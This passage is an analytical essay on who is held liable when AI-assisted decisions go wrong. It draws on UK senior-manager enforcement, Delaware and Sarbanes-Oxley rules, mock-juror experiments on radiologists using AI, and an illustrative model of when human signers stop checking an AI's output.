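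The executives' attestations were identical, apart from Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. Executives who had each examined their own area would probably have described it differently. A reader can't tell from identical wording whether they had looked. The board's papers also did not include the letter it most needed to see.

Liability can encourage this kind of paperwork because some records are safer for a manager than others. Suppose she has £50,000 to spend on checking a lending tool. If she pays for an opinion that her approval process is sound, she will almost certainly get a document that helps her. If she pays for a recheck of 1,000 past decisions, she may learn that 30 were wrong. She would then have to act, and an investigator could later ask why she had not acted sooner. A self-interested manager would prefer the opinion, although the recheck does far more for customers.

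The FCA's factors partly correct this, because they include what a manager should have known as well as what she knew. But the factors only help if investigators ask which tests she could have ordered and did not. If investigators only check that the usual documents exist, they will reward managers for buying the opinion.

### The right to rely on experts

US law gives company directors more explicit protection when they rely on other people. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which governs most large American companies, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records or reports from its staff and outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe an outside expert is competent in the subject, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

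The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive spoke for 20 minutes, and they saw no written valuation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", and found the directors grossly negligent. In a later case about a severance payment at Disney, the court said directors can also lose the protection if they did not in fact rely on the expert, or if they missed something so obvious that no advice could excuse it.

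These conditions would work quite well for AI. A manager could rely on a specialist's validation of a model if the specialist was competent, had tested the model for her intended use, and had told her what the tests did not cover. She could not rely on a validation of a different version, or keep relying on any validation after complaints began. At TSB, such a rule would probably have protected the board, which relied on its chief information officer. It would have protected Abarca less, because he knew that some tests were unfinished when he received the letter.

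Relying on an AI system's own output is different from relying on an expert who has examined it. Delaware's law refers to a "person" with expert competence, and an AI system is not a person. A manager also cannot question a model about its limits and trust its answer as she might trust the answer of an engineer who could lose a licence. If she asks one AI model whether another is safe, she still needs evidence that the first is good at judging safety.

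The Delaware rule is also a weak guide to how often reliance produces good decisions. Since 1986, the state has let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Directors therefore seldom have to prove that their reliance was reasonable. UK regulators give senior managers no comparable exemption.

### Chains of signatures

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' quarterly and annual reports. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls over reporting, and that they have evaluated its disclosure controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

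No chief executive can personally check the accounts of a company with 80 subsidiaries. Many therefore ask the head and the accountant of each subsidiary to sign a similar statement, and those people may ask their own staff to do the same. The Act does not require these internal sign-offs, but they can give a local accountant a reason to mention an invoice that worries her, and can help investigators find out later who knew about it.

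The weakness is that everyone signs only for what they know. If a warehouse manager miscounts the stock, the accountant above him can honestly certify the wrong figure, and so can everyone above her. The assurances at TSB passed along a similar chain, from the suppliers to SABIS, then to Abarca, and then to the board. The suppliers' statements included caveats, but Abarca's paragraph to the board did not mention them.

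AI makes such chains longer. A company that trains a general-purpose model vouches for it to a software firm, which vouches for its lending tool to a bank. The bank's validation team then vouches for the tool to the head of lending. Each may test something different, and perhaps nobody tests how the finished tool treats seasonal workers who apply to this bank for loans.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires checks as well as signatures. Under section 404, management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor, who may recount the stock, must give an opinion on them. The equivalent for AI would be an independent tester who runs the bank's own cases through the tool and reports directly to the board, so that bad news does not have to go through the people it embarrasses. GAO applies the same idea to certifying officers, who may rely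 on a payment system if they have evidence that it works.

### Records that would prove control

A record is good evidence of control if it could have contained bad news and that news would have changed what the firm did. Abarca's best evidence was that he had helped to postpone the migration in 2017, which showed that he was able and willing to stop the project. His 2018 attestation was much weaker evidence because he was repeating what SABIS had told him.

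| Subject | Shows control | Shows mainly that a procedure exists |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Results for the firm's own customers, by group, including the failures | The supplier's statement that the model passed its tests |
| Updates | A dated test of each new version before the firm used it | A contract that requires the supplier to give notice |
| Monitoring | An alarm that went off, and what the manager did about it | A monthly chart on which nobody commented |
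| Expert advice | The questions she asked, the expert's doubts and what she changed | An opinion that the approval process is sound |
| Approval | Proposals that she refused or restricted, with reasons | A signature on every proposal |
| Switching off | A drill in which staff stopped the tool and handled the cases themselves | A written plan for doing so |

Managers could stage some of this evidence. A committee might refuse a few trivial proposals to look independent, or schedule its drill for a quiet Sunday. A committee that approves everything may also have staff who bring it only good proposals. Investigators can reduce these problems by choosing the sample themselves. They could recheck 100 random decisions blind and compare the error rate with the one the manager reported to her board. If she reported 1% and they find 6%, the amount of documentation in her file should count for little.

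It also matters when a record was made. A test report dated the day before launch shows what the manager knew when she decided, while one written after the first complaint may only reflect hindsight. For Addleshaw Goddard's hypothetical manager, an investigator would need records of the decisions staff rechecked during the pilot, the random checks after launch, and the date she first heard that the tool had harmed a customer.

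## Who is blamed and punished when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

UK regulators do not appear to have punished any senior manager over an AI system. Their record on other failures suggests that a manager who carelessly but honestly bought such a system would run a small risk of a modest fine. Most UK investigations of senior managers have ended without a formal penalty for anyone, which gives little support to critics who expect personal liability to produce scapegoats. Experiments with mock jurors give these critics more support.

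### Ten years of UK enforcement

By July 8, 2025, the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of its conduct rules, according to its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025). The investigations had led to eight fines, six of them with a ban, and 22 were still under way. That is about one fine for every ten completed investigations, not counting penalties still open to appeal. The FCA's *2026 fines* (2026) lists another eight people fined under these rules by the end of September 2026, as many in nine months as in the regime's first nine years.

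Senior managers make up only part of these totals. The FCA (2020) reported opening 26 investigations into them in the regime's first four years. Two of its replies to freedom of information requests give outcomes for 2016–2020 (*Reference Case Number* FOI9138) and 2022–2024 (*Reference Case Number* FOI11771). Across both periods, 48 investigations ended with a recorded outcome. Three led to a fine or public censure, one to a ban and one to a written undertaking. The other 43, or 90%, ended without formal action, although supervisors may have dealt with the problem informally in some cases.

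### Dishonesty and poor oversight

Of the eight people fined in 2026, seven had failed to act with integrity. The eighth had failed to use due skill, care and diligence, and paid £20,000. The FCA's list does not say whether any of the eight were senior managers. In five earlier cases, brought by the FCA, the PRA or both, the person fined clearly was one:

| Senior manager | Year | Fine | Reason |
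|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, Barclays | 2018 | £642,430 | Tried to identify a whistleblower |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | 2023 | £81,620 | Did not oversee a supplier properly |
| Iain Hunter, Wyelands Bank | 2024 | £118,808 | Did not ensure adequate controls on large exposures to connected borrowers |
| Kristo Käärmann, Wise | 2024 | £350,000 | Did not tell the FCA about his personal tax problems |
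| Jes Staley, Barclays | 2025 | £1,107,307 | Approved a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein |

Only Abarca and Hunter were punished for poor oversight, and a manager who relied too heavily on an AI system would probably be punished for the same failing. Their fines were the smallest of the five. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* explains that the PRA started with 25% of Hunter's relevant income and added a tenth of that for deterrence. Hunter also gave an undertaking equivalent to a ban, which could cost a banker far more than the fine.

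MoneyAge's *Former banking non-executive director fined £72k by PRA* reports that the PRA later fined one of Wyelands's non-executive directors about £72,000. The PRA did not find that the director had been dishonest. Linklaters suggests that regulators may prefer to settle cases as negligence because proving deliberate misconduct could require a long and expensive tribunal case. The number of negligence cases is therefore an imperfect guide to how often regulators pursue honest mistakes.

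The FCA's stated reasons for its 2025 and 2026 fines do not mention AI. That could change, since the FCA has reportedly found failings in AI use at more than 200 firms, but the change may take years. FCA investigations that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted 62 months on average, according to the law firm Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025). The FCA says its newer investigations are faster.

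### Does a low count mean that the rule works?

If the threat of punishment makes managers careful, few of them will deserve to be punished. In the FCA's consultation, 71% of respondents agreed that the regime had improved conduct and soundness within firms, and only 8% disagreed. But several complained that there had been too few cases against individuals, and feared that this would weaken the deterrent.

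In Financial Reporter's *FCA secures just one enforcement action under SMCR*, the consultancy Bovill argued that the low number of enforcement actions was not a sign of deterrence, because the FCA had closed so many cases without action. This doesn't quite follow, since the FCA would also close many cases if the managers it investigated had taken reasonable steps.

In 2025, the FCA fined Nationwide, Monzo and two Barclays companies almost £108 million in total, mostly over weak controls. Its list of that year's fines (FCA, 2025) includes no individual fined for those failures, as Staley's fine concerned the letter. Deterrence cannot explain this, because the breaches had already happened. There may be good reasons why no manager was fined, since part of Barclays's breach predated the regime and a firm can break a rule even if every manager acted reasonably. Still, I think the count is low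 more because cases against managers are hard to prove than because failures are rare.

The regime may nevertheless deter people more than you would expect from the number of fines. Respondents told the FCA that an investigation can damage a person's career and wellbeing whatever the outcome, so a manager who is cleared after five years may still have been harmed.

### False certifications in the United States

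Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American executives can go to prison for false certification, a much harsher penalty than these fines on British executives. But prosecutors have rarely convicted anyone of it, and regulators more often add a false certification claim to a civil fraud case.

The first big test was HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included certifying false accounts, and received a 27-month sentence. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also certified the accounts. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, although all five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. In 2009, a judge in a civil case found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

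Under Sarbanes-Oxley, prosecutors must prove that an executive knew the report was false, which protects an executive who can plausibly say that nobody told him. UK regulators need only prove that the manager took inadequate steps. An executive who never asked how an AI system performed would therefore have a better defence under Sarbanes-Oxley than under the UK regime.

Another part of the Act requires no proof of personal fault. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief may have to return bonuses and profits from selling company shares. Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although regulators had not accused him of taking part in the company's fraud. Under a similar rule for AI, a manager could have to return a bonus earned from a faulty system without anyone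 having to prove what the manager knew.

### Senior people or junior people?

Sanctions have fallen on junior people in some cases but not in others. At DocX, the founder went to prison and most of the signers faced no charges. Patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed its denials. But in Tempe, only the safety driver faced criminal charges, and judges fine the lawyers who file invented citations, not the companies whose tools generate them.

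The people punished in these cases had usually done something easy to prove, such as lying, looking at a phone or citing a court case that does not exist. This puts people who operate AI systems or sign off on their decisions at a disadvantage. If a reviewer approves a bad loan, her name is on the approval in the file, but the only evidence that an executive doubled her workload two years earlier may be a budget.

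The size of the firm probably also affects who is held accountable. Ashurst reports that seven of the 45 investigations the FCA opened into individuals between November 2024 and July 2025 concerned senior managers. Based on their roles, it suspects these managers work at smaller firms. At a small lender, the person who chose an AI tool may also be the one who uses it, so investigators have only one person to question. At a large bank, four executives may each have made part of the decision. The regime may therefore be weakest at the firms whose AI systems affect the most customers.

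Public records could also miss many junior staff who are scapegoated. In the FCA's consultation, 57% of respondents agreed that the regime had made it easier for firms to discipline their own staff. A bank may dismiss an underwriter for approving bad loans that an AI recommended without any regulator fining or banning her, and she would then not appear in the FCA's figures for fines.

### When the AI saw what the doctor missed

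Because AI cases are still rare in court, researchers have asked members of the public to judge imaginary ones. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality. One case involved a brain bleed and the other a chest abnormality.

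The researchers randomly varied what people read about AI. In the brain case, the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the verdicts differed widely.

| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
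| The AI found it | Almost 75% |

When a radiologist misses a bleed, her risk of losing a lawsuit falls a little if the AI missed it too, and rises by much more if the AI caught it. On these figures, once the AI catches more than about a quarter of the bleeds she misses, she is more likely to lose a case over a missed bleed than if she had used no AI. She may still be better off overall if the AI helps her miss fewer bleeds.

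Harsher verdicts may be fair. A radiologist whose AI flagged the bleeding had a warning, much like a manager whose risk team told her about a faulty tool. Whether it was careless to dismiss the warning depends on how many of the AI's flags are false alarms. If only one flag in ten is real, a doctor who dismisses a flag will usually be right. Jurors need that figure to judge the radiologist fairly. Bernstein reports that people who learn that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. He suspects that people otherwise think of AI as "magic".

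### A second look

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment on whether the order of work matters. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, she looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she looked at the scan both before and after seeing the result. Almost 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she looked once, compared with 53% when she looked twice. If the two groups were the same size, the difference of about 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

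Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer is good practice, but in this case the radiologist missed the bleeding both times, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The second reading helped only the radiologist, so a hospital could adopt the two-step procedure mainly to win lawsuits, while rushing both readings.

Fear of blame can also push doctors towards the AI's answer. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, points out that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI and is wrong will have the disagreement used against her. If she instead follows the AI's false alarm, the patient bears the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone shares the cost.

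Participants in these experiments read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims settle before a trial, so even if the experiments predict verdicts accurately, jurors' views would affect doctors mainly through the size of settlements. Participants also judged only the radiologist's liability, so the results show what makes people blame a doctor more or less, but not whether they would rather blame the doctor than the hospital or the AI's maker.

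### Dividing blame between person, AI and institution

*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) summarises surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while doctors more often blamed developers and institutions. In experiments it also cites, mock jurors did not judge doctors more harshly for following AI advice that matched standard care, and participants blamed institutions more after an accident involving AI unless the doctor had visibly engaged with the system's output. Visible engagement may therefore protect the hospital as well as the patient, which gives the hospital a reason to want a doctor's name on the decision.

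People's beliefs about AI also affect whom they blame. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, asked 48 people to divide responsibility between an analyst and an AI system. Those who believed more strongly that automation should be perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI more. This seems to contradict Bernstein's suspicion that faith in AI makes jurors harsher on doctors, but both could be right, because a person who expects a perfect machine may resent a human who overrules it when it is right and feel let down by the machine when it is wrong. The result is tentative because the sample was small.

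Dina and colleagues plan a more direct test of the scapegoat claim and aim to recruit 300 Romanian adults. Each participant will read about four ways of planning facial surgery, ranging from AI that analyses images to AI that writes a plan the surgeon rarely changes, and will divide responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty. The researchers expect blame to move from the surgeon to the developer as the AI takes over. If the surgeon's share hardly falls, participants will be blaming the surgeon for decisions he or she barely influenced.

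### Insurance and indemnities

Even when a court or regulator holds someone liable, somebody else may pay. Regulatory fines in the UK are an exception. The FCA bars firms from paying an employee's fine and from buying or claiming on insurance against fines, and company law stops companies from indemnifying their directors against regulatory penalties. Firms and insurers may still pay a manager's legal fees, which over a five-year investigation could easily exceed Abarca's fine.

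An employer's punishment of a manager can also reduce the manager's fine. *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* (Umesh, 2026) reports that a tribunal cut Staley's second fine from £1.8 million because the FCA had counted deferred shares that Barclays later cancelled. In June 2026, the FCA proposed to stop counting bonuses it knows will not be paid, but to make clear that it may raise any fine too small to deter the person, given their income or assets. It finalised changes to its penalty policy in November, according to *FCA raises minimum market abuse penalty to £150,000* (Professional Adviser, 2026).

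Compensation claims are much easier to insure than fines. Large companies buy insurance that pays for their directors' legal defence and most settlements, though it usually excludes fraud proven in court. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs with their own money. Executives are more exposed, but they have the same kind of cover.

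Malpractice insurance likewise pays most of what doctors owe to injured patients, but it does not protect a doctor's reputation. American insurers must report these payments to a national database, which hospitals check before they let a doctor practise.

Liability insurance removes much of the financial threat to people who are careless but honest, and leaves the threat to their careers. That threat may be enough to keep an executive or a surgeon with a valuable career careful. But the insurance does little for a junior reviewer whose employer dismisses her after an AI's mistake, because it doesn't cover her main loss, which is her job.

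### What would confirm or refute the scapegoat claim

A fair test would cover every serious failure of an AI-assisted decision in one industry over five years, including those for which nobody was punished. For each failure, researchers would record who chose the system, who set the workload and who approved the decision. They would also record what each of these people knew, what they could have done, and what happened to them afterwards, including any dismissals, settlements or fines.

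The scapegoat claim would be stronger if people who lacked the time, information or authority to prevent the failure regularly lost their jobs or licences, while those who had set their working conditions kept theirs. It would be weaker if investigators usually cleared such people and punished executives who had ignored warnings, or people who had signed off on decisions they could have checked but did not.

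Planting errors for reviewers to find could help show whether someone who signed off on a mistake was careless or had little chance of catching it. If reviewers with the same job and workload catch 80% of similar planted errors, a reviewer who missed the real one may well have been careless. If they catch 10%, almost anyone in her place would have missed it, and punishing her would do nothing to prevent the next mistake.

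Researchers might also find that hardly anyone, senior or junior, is punished. The UK's public record on poor oversight is closest to this so far. Such a finding would count against the scapegoat claim, but would also make it harder to argue that fear of punishment keeps managers in control.

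## Does personal liability reduce how much is delegated?

A punishment that regulators rarely impose can still change what people do if it is heavy and mistakes are common. But as an AI system makes fewer mistakes, the same punishment gives a signer less reason to check the system's work, and an employer can pay less for the signature. Personal liability therefore probably slows delegation while a system is new and unreliable, then loses much of its effect. In medicine, it may eventually encourage delegation by making it riskier to overrule an AI than to follow it.

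### An illustrative model

Suppose a signer considers only her own costs. She checks a decision when

p × d × q × S > c

- p is the chance that the AI is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check finds the error.
- q is the chance that a missed error leads to punishment.
- S is what the punishment would cost her.
- c is what the check costs her in time or lost pay.

The figures below are invented to show how the model works. A check costs £20 and finds 70% of errors, 5% of missed errors lead to punishment, and punishment costs her £50,000.

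| | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 0.2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| What a check is worth to her | £35 | £3.50 |
| Does she check? | Yes | No |
| Errors that get through | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Expected liability if she signs unread | £50 | £5 |
| Least she would accept for signing | £35 (a £20 check and £15 of remaining risk) | £5 |

Customers do better with the more accurate AI because errors fall by two-thirds. But a person no longer makes the decisions, even though the same name appears on every one.

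The figures in the last row affect how much the firm delegates. If having the AI prepare a decision saves £30 of staff time, the firm will not pay £35 for a signature, so it leaves the work with its staff. Once the signature costs £5, the firm hands the work to the AI. In this example, liability limits delegation only until the AI improves enough to bring down the cost of a signature.

The signer stops checking when the AI's error rate falls below about 1.14%, so around that point a more accurate AI can lead to more mistakes. At an error rate of 1.2% she still checks, and 0.36% of decisions are wrong after her review. At 1.1% she stops checking, and 1.1% of decisions are wrong. Real signers differ in what they have to lose and how fast they read, so the change would be more gradual, but mistakes could still rise after a firm bought a better system.

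The model also assumes that she knows how often the AI is wrong, which she learns mainly by checking. If she signs 400 files a month but reads only 20, and the error rate climbs back to 2%, she will take about three and a half months on average to find the first error. By then she will have signed almost 30 wrong decisions.

Most professionals care about more than their own penalties. A doctor might give up £10,000 of her own money to avoid harming a patient. At an error rate of 0.2%, this concern makes a check worth another £14 to her. The total is then £17.50, which is still less than the check costs.

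### When it is right to stop checking

At the lower error rate, a signer would have to check about 714 decisions to catch one error, which would cost roughly £14,300. That is worth paying to catch a missed brain bleed, but not a wrongly refused payment for a routine blood test.

The signer has no reason to make that comparison. A missed error costs her £2,500 on average (5% of £50,000), however much it harms the patient. She will stop checking too early if the harm is much greater than that, and check for too long if it is smaller. A licensing board could reduce the problem by setting higher penalties for errors that could do more harm, so that signers have more reason to read the files that matter most.

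### Higher penalties, audits and planted errors

The penalty would have to rise from £50,000 to about £286,000 to make checking worthwhile at an error rate of 0.2%. If the error rate fell tenfold again, to 0.02%, the penalty would have to reach £2.9 million. Few signers could pay that, just as the bank manager with £1 million could not pay for a £500 million fault.

Very heavy penalties would also affect who is willing to sign. A mid-career surgeon might refuse, but the firm could pay much less for the signature of an engineer who has few assets and is about to retire, because the penalty would hardly threaten him.

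Audits work by raising the chance of punishment. In this example, that chance would have to rise from 5% to about 29%, so auditors would need to recheck a quarter of all decisions, even if they caught every error in those decisions. At an error rate of 0.02%, even certain punishment would not be enough, because a check would still be worth only £7.

Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to supervise firms' use of AI more closely (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026), so UK managers' chance of being punished may be rising.

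Real errors are rare, so an employer can plant known ones to test whether a reviewer is checking. If it plants an error in one file in 100, a reviewer who handles 4,400 files a year will meet 44 of them. She should find about 31 if she checks every file and none if she never checks, so the employer can tell which she is doing before a real error harms a customer.

The test works only if the planted errors look real and the employer wants to know the result. Checking 4,400 files at £20 each costs £88,000 a year. An employer that hoped to save this money has little reason to run a test that could show the checks are needed, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

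### One fault in a million decisions

In the model, each error is a separate accident, but AI errors often share a cause. Suppose a lender's AI handles a million applications a year and gets 2,000 of them wrong, all because a supplier's update made it misread one type of employment contract. About 230 people sign its decisions, and each signs roughly nine of the wrong ones.

If each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding an error and reviewers differ in what they notice, some will find it quickly. But if the misreading looks equally plausible to all of them, there may be a 70% chance that everyone can see the error and a 30% chance that no one can, in which case 230 signatures offer no more protection than one.

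The chance of punishment also changes. Discovery becomes much more likely, because one customer's complaint could lead investigators to all 2,000 errors. But a regulator can hardly ban 230 people for the same mistake, so it might punish nobody, a few of them, or whoever accepted the update.

The first reviewer to report the fault protects every later applicant, but she does not include that benefit in her calculation. The lender can find the fault much more cheaply than its signers can. Checking all million decisions would cost £20 million. Checking 1,000 at random would cost £20,000 and give a 75% chance of finding at least one bad decision, and checking 2,000 would raise that chance to 94%. Both percentages assume that reviewers can recognise the error when they see it.

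Only someone with authority over the whole process can order that sample, so shared faults strengthen the case for making managers liable and weaken the case for making signers liable. Shared faults can also affect several companies at once. Mills warns that as firms and consumers delegate more, the danger shifts from harm within one firm to harm across the system. If fifty lenders use the same model, the first to find a fault may have no reason to tell the others.

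### Does fear of liability slow adoption?

Most of the evidence that personal liability reduces delegation comes from what firms tell officials. In the inquiry for its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee seems to have heard that worry about personal liability may discourage some firms from using AI. But according to Addleshaw Goddard, the Committee also found that UK financial firms had adopted AI widely, led by insurers and international banks. Executives at those insurers and banks are subject to the same personal liability as executives at other firms, so it has evidently not stopped them from adopting AI.

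Rathi and Edwards, who head the FCA and the UK's data protection regulator, write in *Tech, trust and teamwork* that firms worry about who is responsible when another company's AI tool goes wrong. They say this "can lead to reluctance", especially under the senior managers regime. But in a survey of 118 financial firms, 85% were using AI or planning to. One in five named FCA rules as a constraint, and one in three named data protection.

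The one in five were answering a question about FCA rules in general, so presumably only some had personal liability in mind. When the two regulators met industry leaders in May 2025, they heard very little about specific rules being an obstacle. Firms, particularly small ones, mainly wanted examples of good practice. Firms also have an interest in telling regulators that liability deters them, because the regulators might then reduce that liability.

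Adoption is a poor measure of delegation. A bank that uses AI to summarise contracts and one that lets it refuse mortgages both count as adopters, though only the second has handed over a decision. The UK regime covered banks before other firms, so researchers could run a better test by comparing how quickly the two groups automated similar decisions between 2016 and 2019. The systems of that period were much simpler than today's, but the comparison would be based on what firms did rather than what they told a regulator.

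### How doctors respond to the fear of a lawsuit

Surveys of doctors suggest that liability changes their decisions but does not always make those decisions more careful. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists. Most said they practised defensively, making some choices to protect themselves from legal trouble. Younger and less experienced psychiatrists were more likely to do so. Having faced a complaint before was not the main difference between those who practised defensively and those who did not.

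This fits the model if q is the signer's own estimate of the chance of punishment. A young doctor who has never faced a complaint may greatly overestimate the risk, and an experienced one may underestimate it. Italian law also holds psychiatrists responsible for some of their patients' actions, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

In 2005, David Studdert and colleagues reported that 93% of the 824 Pennsylvania specialists they surveyed in high-risk fields practised defensive medicine, often by ordering tests they did not think necessary. A doctor with that habit could treat an AI's opinion as one more test. Liability would then increase the use of AI, but the doctor might still make the decision herself, at least while she and the AI agreed.

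### Bankers with less to lose

The most convincing evidence that personal liability makes people more cautious comes from nineteenth-century banks. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England between 1867 and 1880, when new laws were protecting a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. This limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect, so two men could run similar banks with different amounts to lose.

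Banks whose managers had married after a law reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878. The effects were greatest where the law had reduced a banker's liability most, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. However, wedding dates are not random, and men who married later may differ in other ways.

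A common argument for limiting liability is that fear of it makes people turn down good investments as well as bad ones. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that limiting liability had increased firms' investment at the county level. This is encouraging for defenders of personal liability, who have to show that the extra caution does more good than harm.

But these bankers faced a much stronger threat than most people who answer for AI today. If the bank failed, creditors could pursue the household's wealth, and the bankers had no modern liability insurance to cover the claims. A UK senior manager's employer can pay her legal fees, and most investigations end without a penalty. The study shows that liability can restrain risk-taking when the loss is large and likely, but not that a small chance of a modest fine has the same effect.

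People who take fewer risks also don't necessarily delegate less. A cautious banker would avoid an untested AI, but he might prefer a proven one to an error-prone clerk. In the model, a signer who approves a clerk's work unread faces an expected liability of £50 if the clerk is wrong in 2% of cases. Replacing the clerk with an AI that is wrong in 0.2% of cases cuts this to £5, so liability gives her a reason to choose whichever makes fewer errors.

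### What UK managers said about their own regime

The PRA's review of the UK's modern rules, the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), examined whether they had changed behaviour and included a survey of firms. Of the senior managers who took part, 94% said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the senior managers and certification regime* (2020).

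Despite the strong agreement, the survey is weak evidence. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that it covered about 120 firms, less than a tenth of the 1,500 that the PRA regulates. Respondents were also describing their own conduct to their regulator. Everyone Reid interviewed about the regime asked to remain anonymous because the subject was so sensitive, which suggests that managers may not have been entirely candid with the PRA.

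The evaluation had trouble separating the regime's effects from those of other reforms. For example, firms were adjusting executives' pay after things went wrong, but new pay rules had also come in, so it was unclear how much the regime had added.

The evaluation also found that managers' early nervousness had faded as they got used to the rules. They may have learned that a careful manager had little to fear, or that almost nobody was punished. Jones, a journalist who covered the evaluation, reported that the small number of sanctions surprised lawyers. If the second explanation is right, managers' estimate of q was falling, which gave them less reason to check. The same could happen with AI as signers approve thousands of decisions and hear of no one being punished.

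### When overruling the AI becomes the risk

A signer can get into trouble for rejecting a right decision as well as for approving a wrong one. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued that once machines diagnose better than people do, malpractice law may oblige doctors to rely on them. A doctor who wrongly overruled the machine would then have departed from the standard of care, while one who followed it and was wrong would have a defence.

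How much this distorts a decision depends on how much likelier someone is to be punished for wrongly overruling the AI than for wrongly following it. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI, one of them must be right, and the penalty would be the same for either mistake. If she considers only her own risk, she will overrule the AI only when she is sure enough that it is wrong.

| Chance of punishment for wrongly overruling the AI, compared with wrongly following it | How sure she must be that the AI is wrong |
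|---|---|
| A quarter as high | More than 20% |
| The same | More than 50% |
| Four times as high | More than 80% |
| Nine times as high | More than 90% |

In the third row, a doctor who is 75% sure the AI is wrong will follow it anyway. She also has less reason to check, because a check that leaves her 75% sure will not change her decision. Liability would then penalise the independent judgement it was meant to protect.

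Medicine has traditionally been closer to the first row. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in the journal *JAMA* in 2019 that the law gave doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who followed an unusual recommendation and harmed a patient risked being held liable, while one who ignored it and gave the usual treatment was fairly safe.

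That protection is weakening. Madeira and colleagues write that once a hospital presents a system as validated, psychiatrists may feel exposed if they depart from its advice without recording why, and equally exposed if they follow it and the patient is harmed. They leave open whether a court would consider such a departure prudent or negligent. European law will not settle this soon, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on fault in AI cases, leaving the matter to each country's courts.

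Jurors may fault doctors for not relying on AI before judges do. In the brain-bleed experiment, mock jurors were much harsher on a radiologist when the AI had found the bleed she missed. Courts can also require more than a profession's usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors liable for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although eye doctors did not routinely test people of that age. A court could similarly hold a doctor liable for not using an AI tool that is cheap, safe and accurate.

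Older software suggests that the change is not inevitable, since a tool has to be right most of the time before following it can become the standard. Hospital computers have warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations for decades, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring one is ordinary practice and not in itself careless.

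Medicine is therefore probably closest to the reversal in narrow tasks where researchers can measure accuracy against a known answer, such as reading mammograms or retinal photographs. A doctor may soon need a good reason to overrule a well-tested system in these tasks. Psychiatry is further away because much of the evidence is what the patient says. If a patient describes worsening suicidal thoughts and the software rates the risk as low, a psychiatrist who believes the patient has a reason for overruling the software that a court could understand.

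Madeira and colleagues propose that clinicians record their reasons both when they follow an AI's advice in a high-stakes case and when they reject it. This would put the same burden on both choices.
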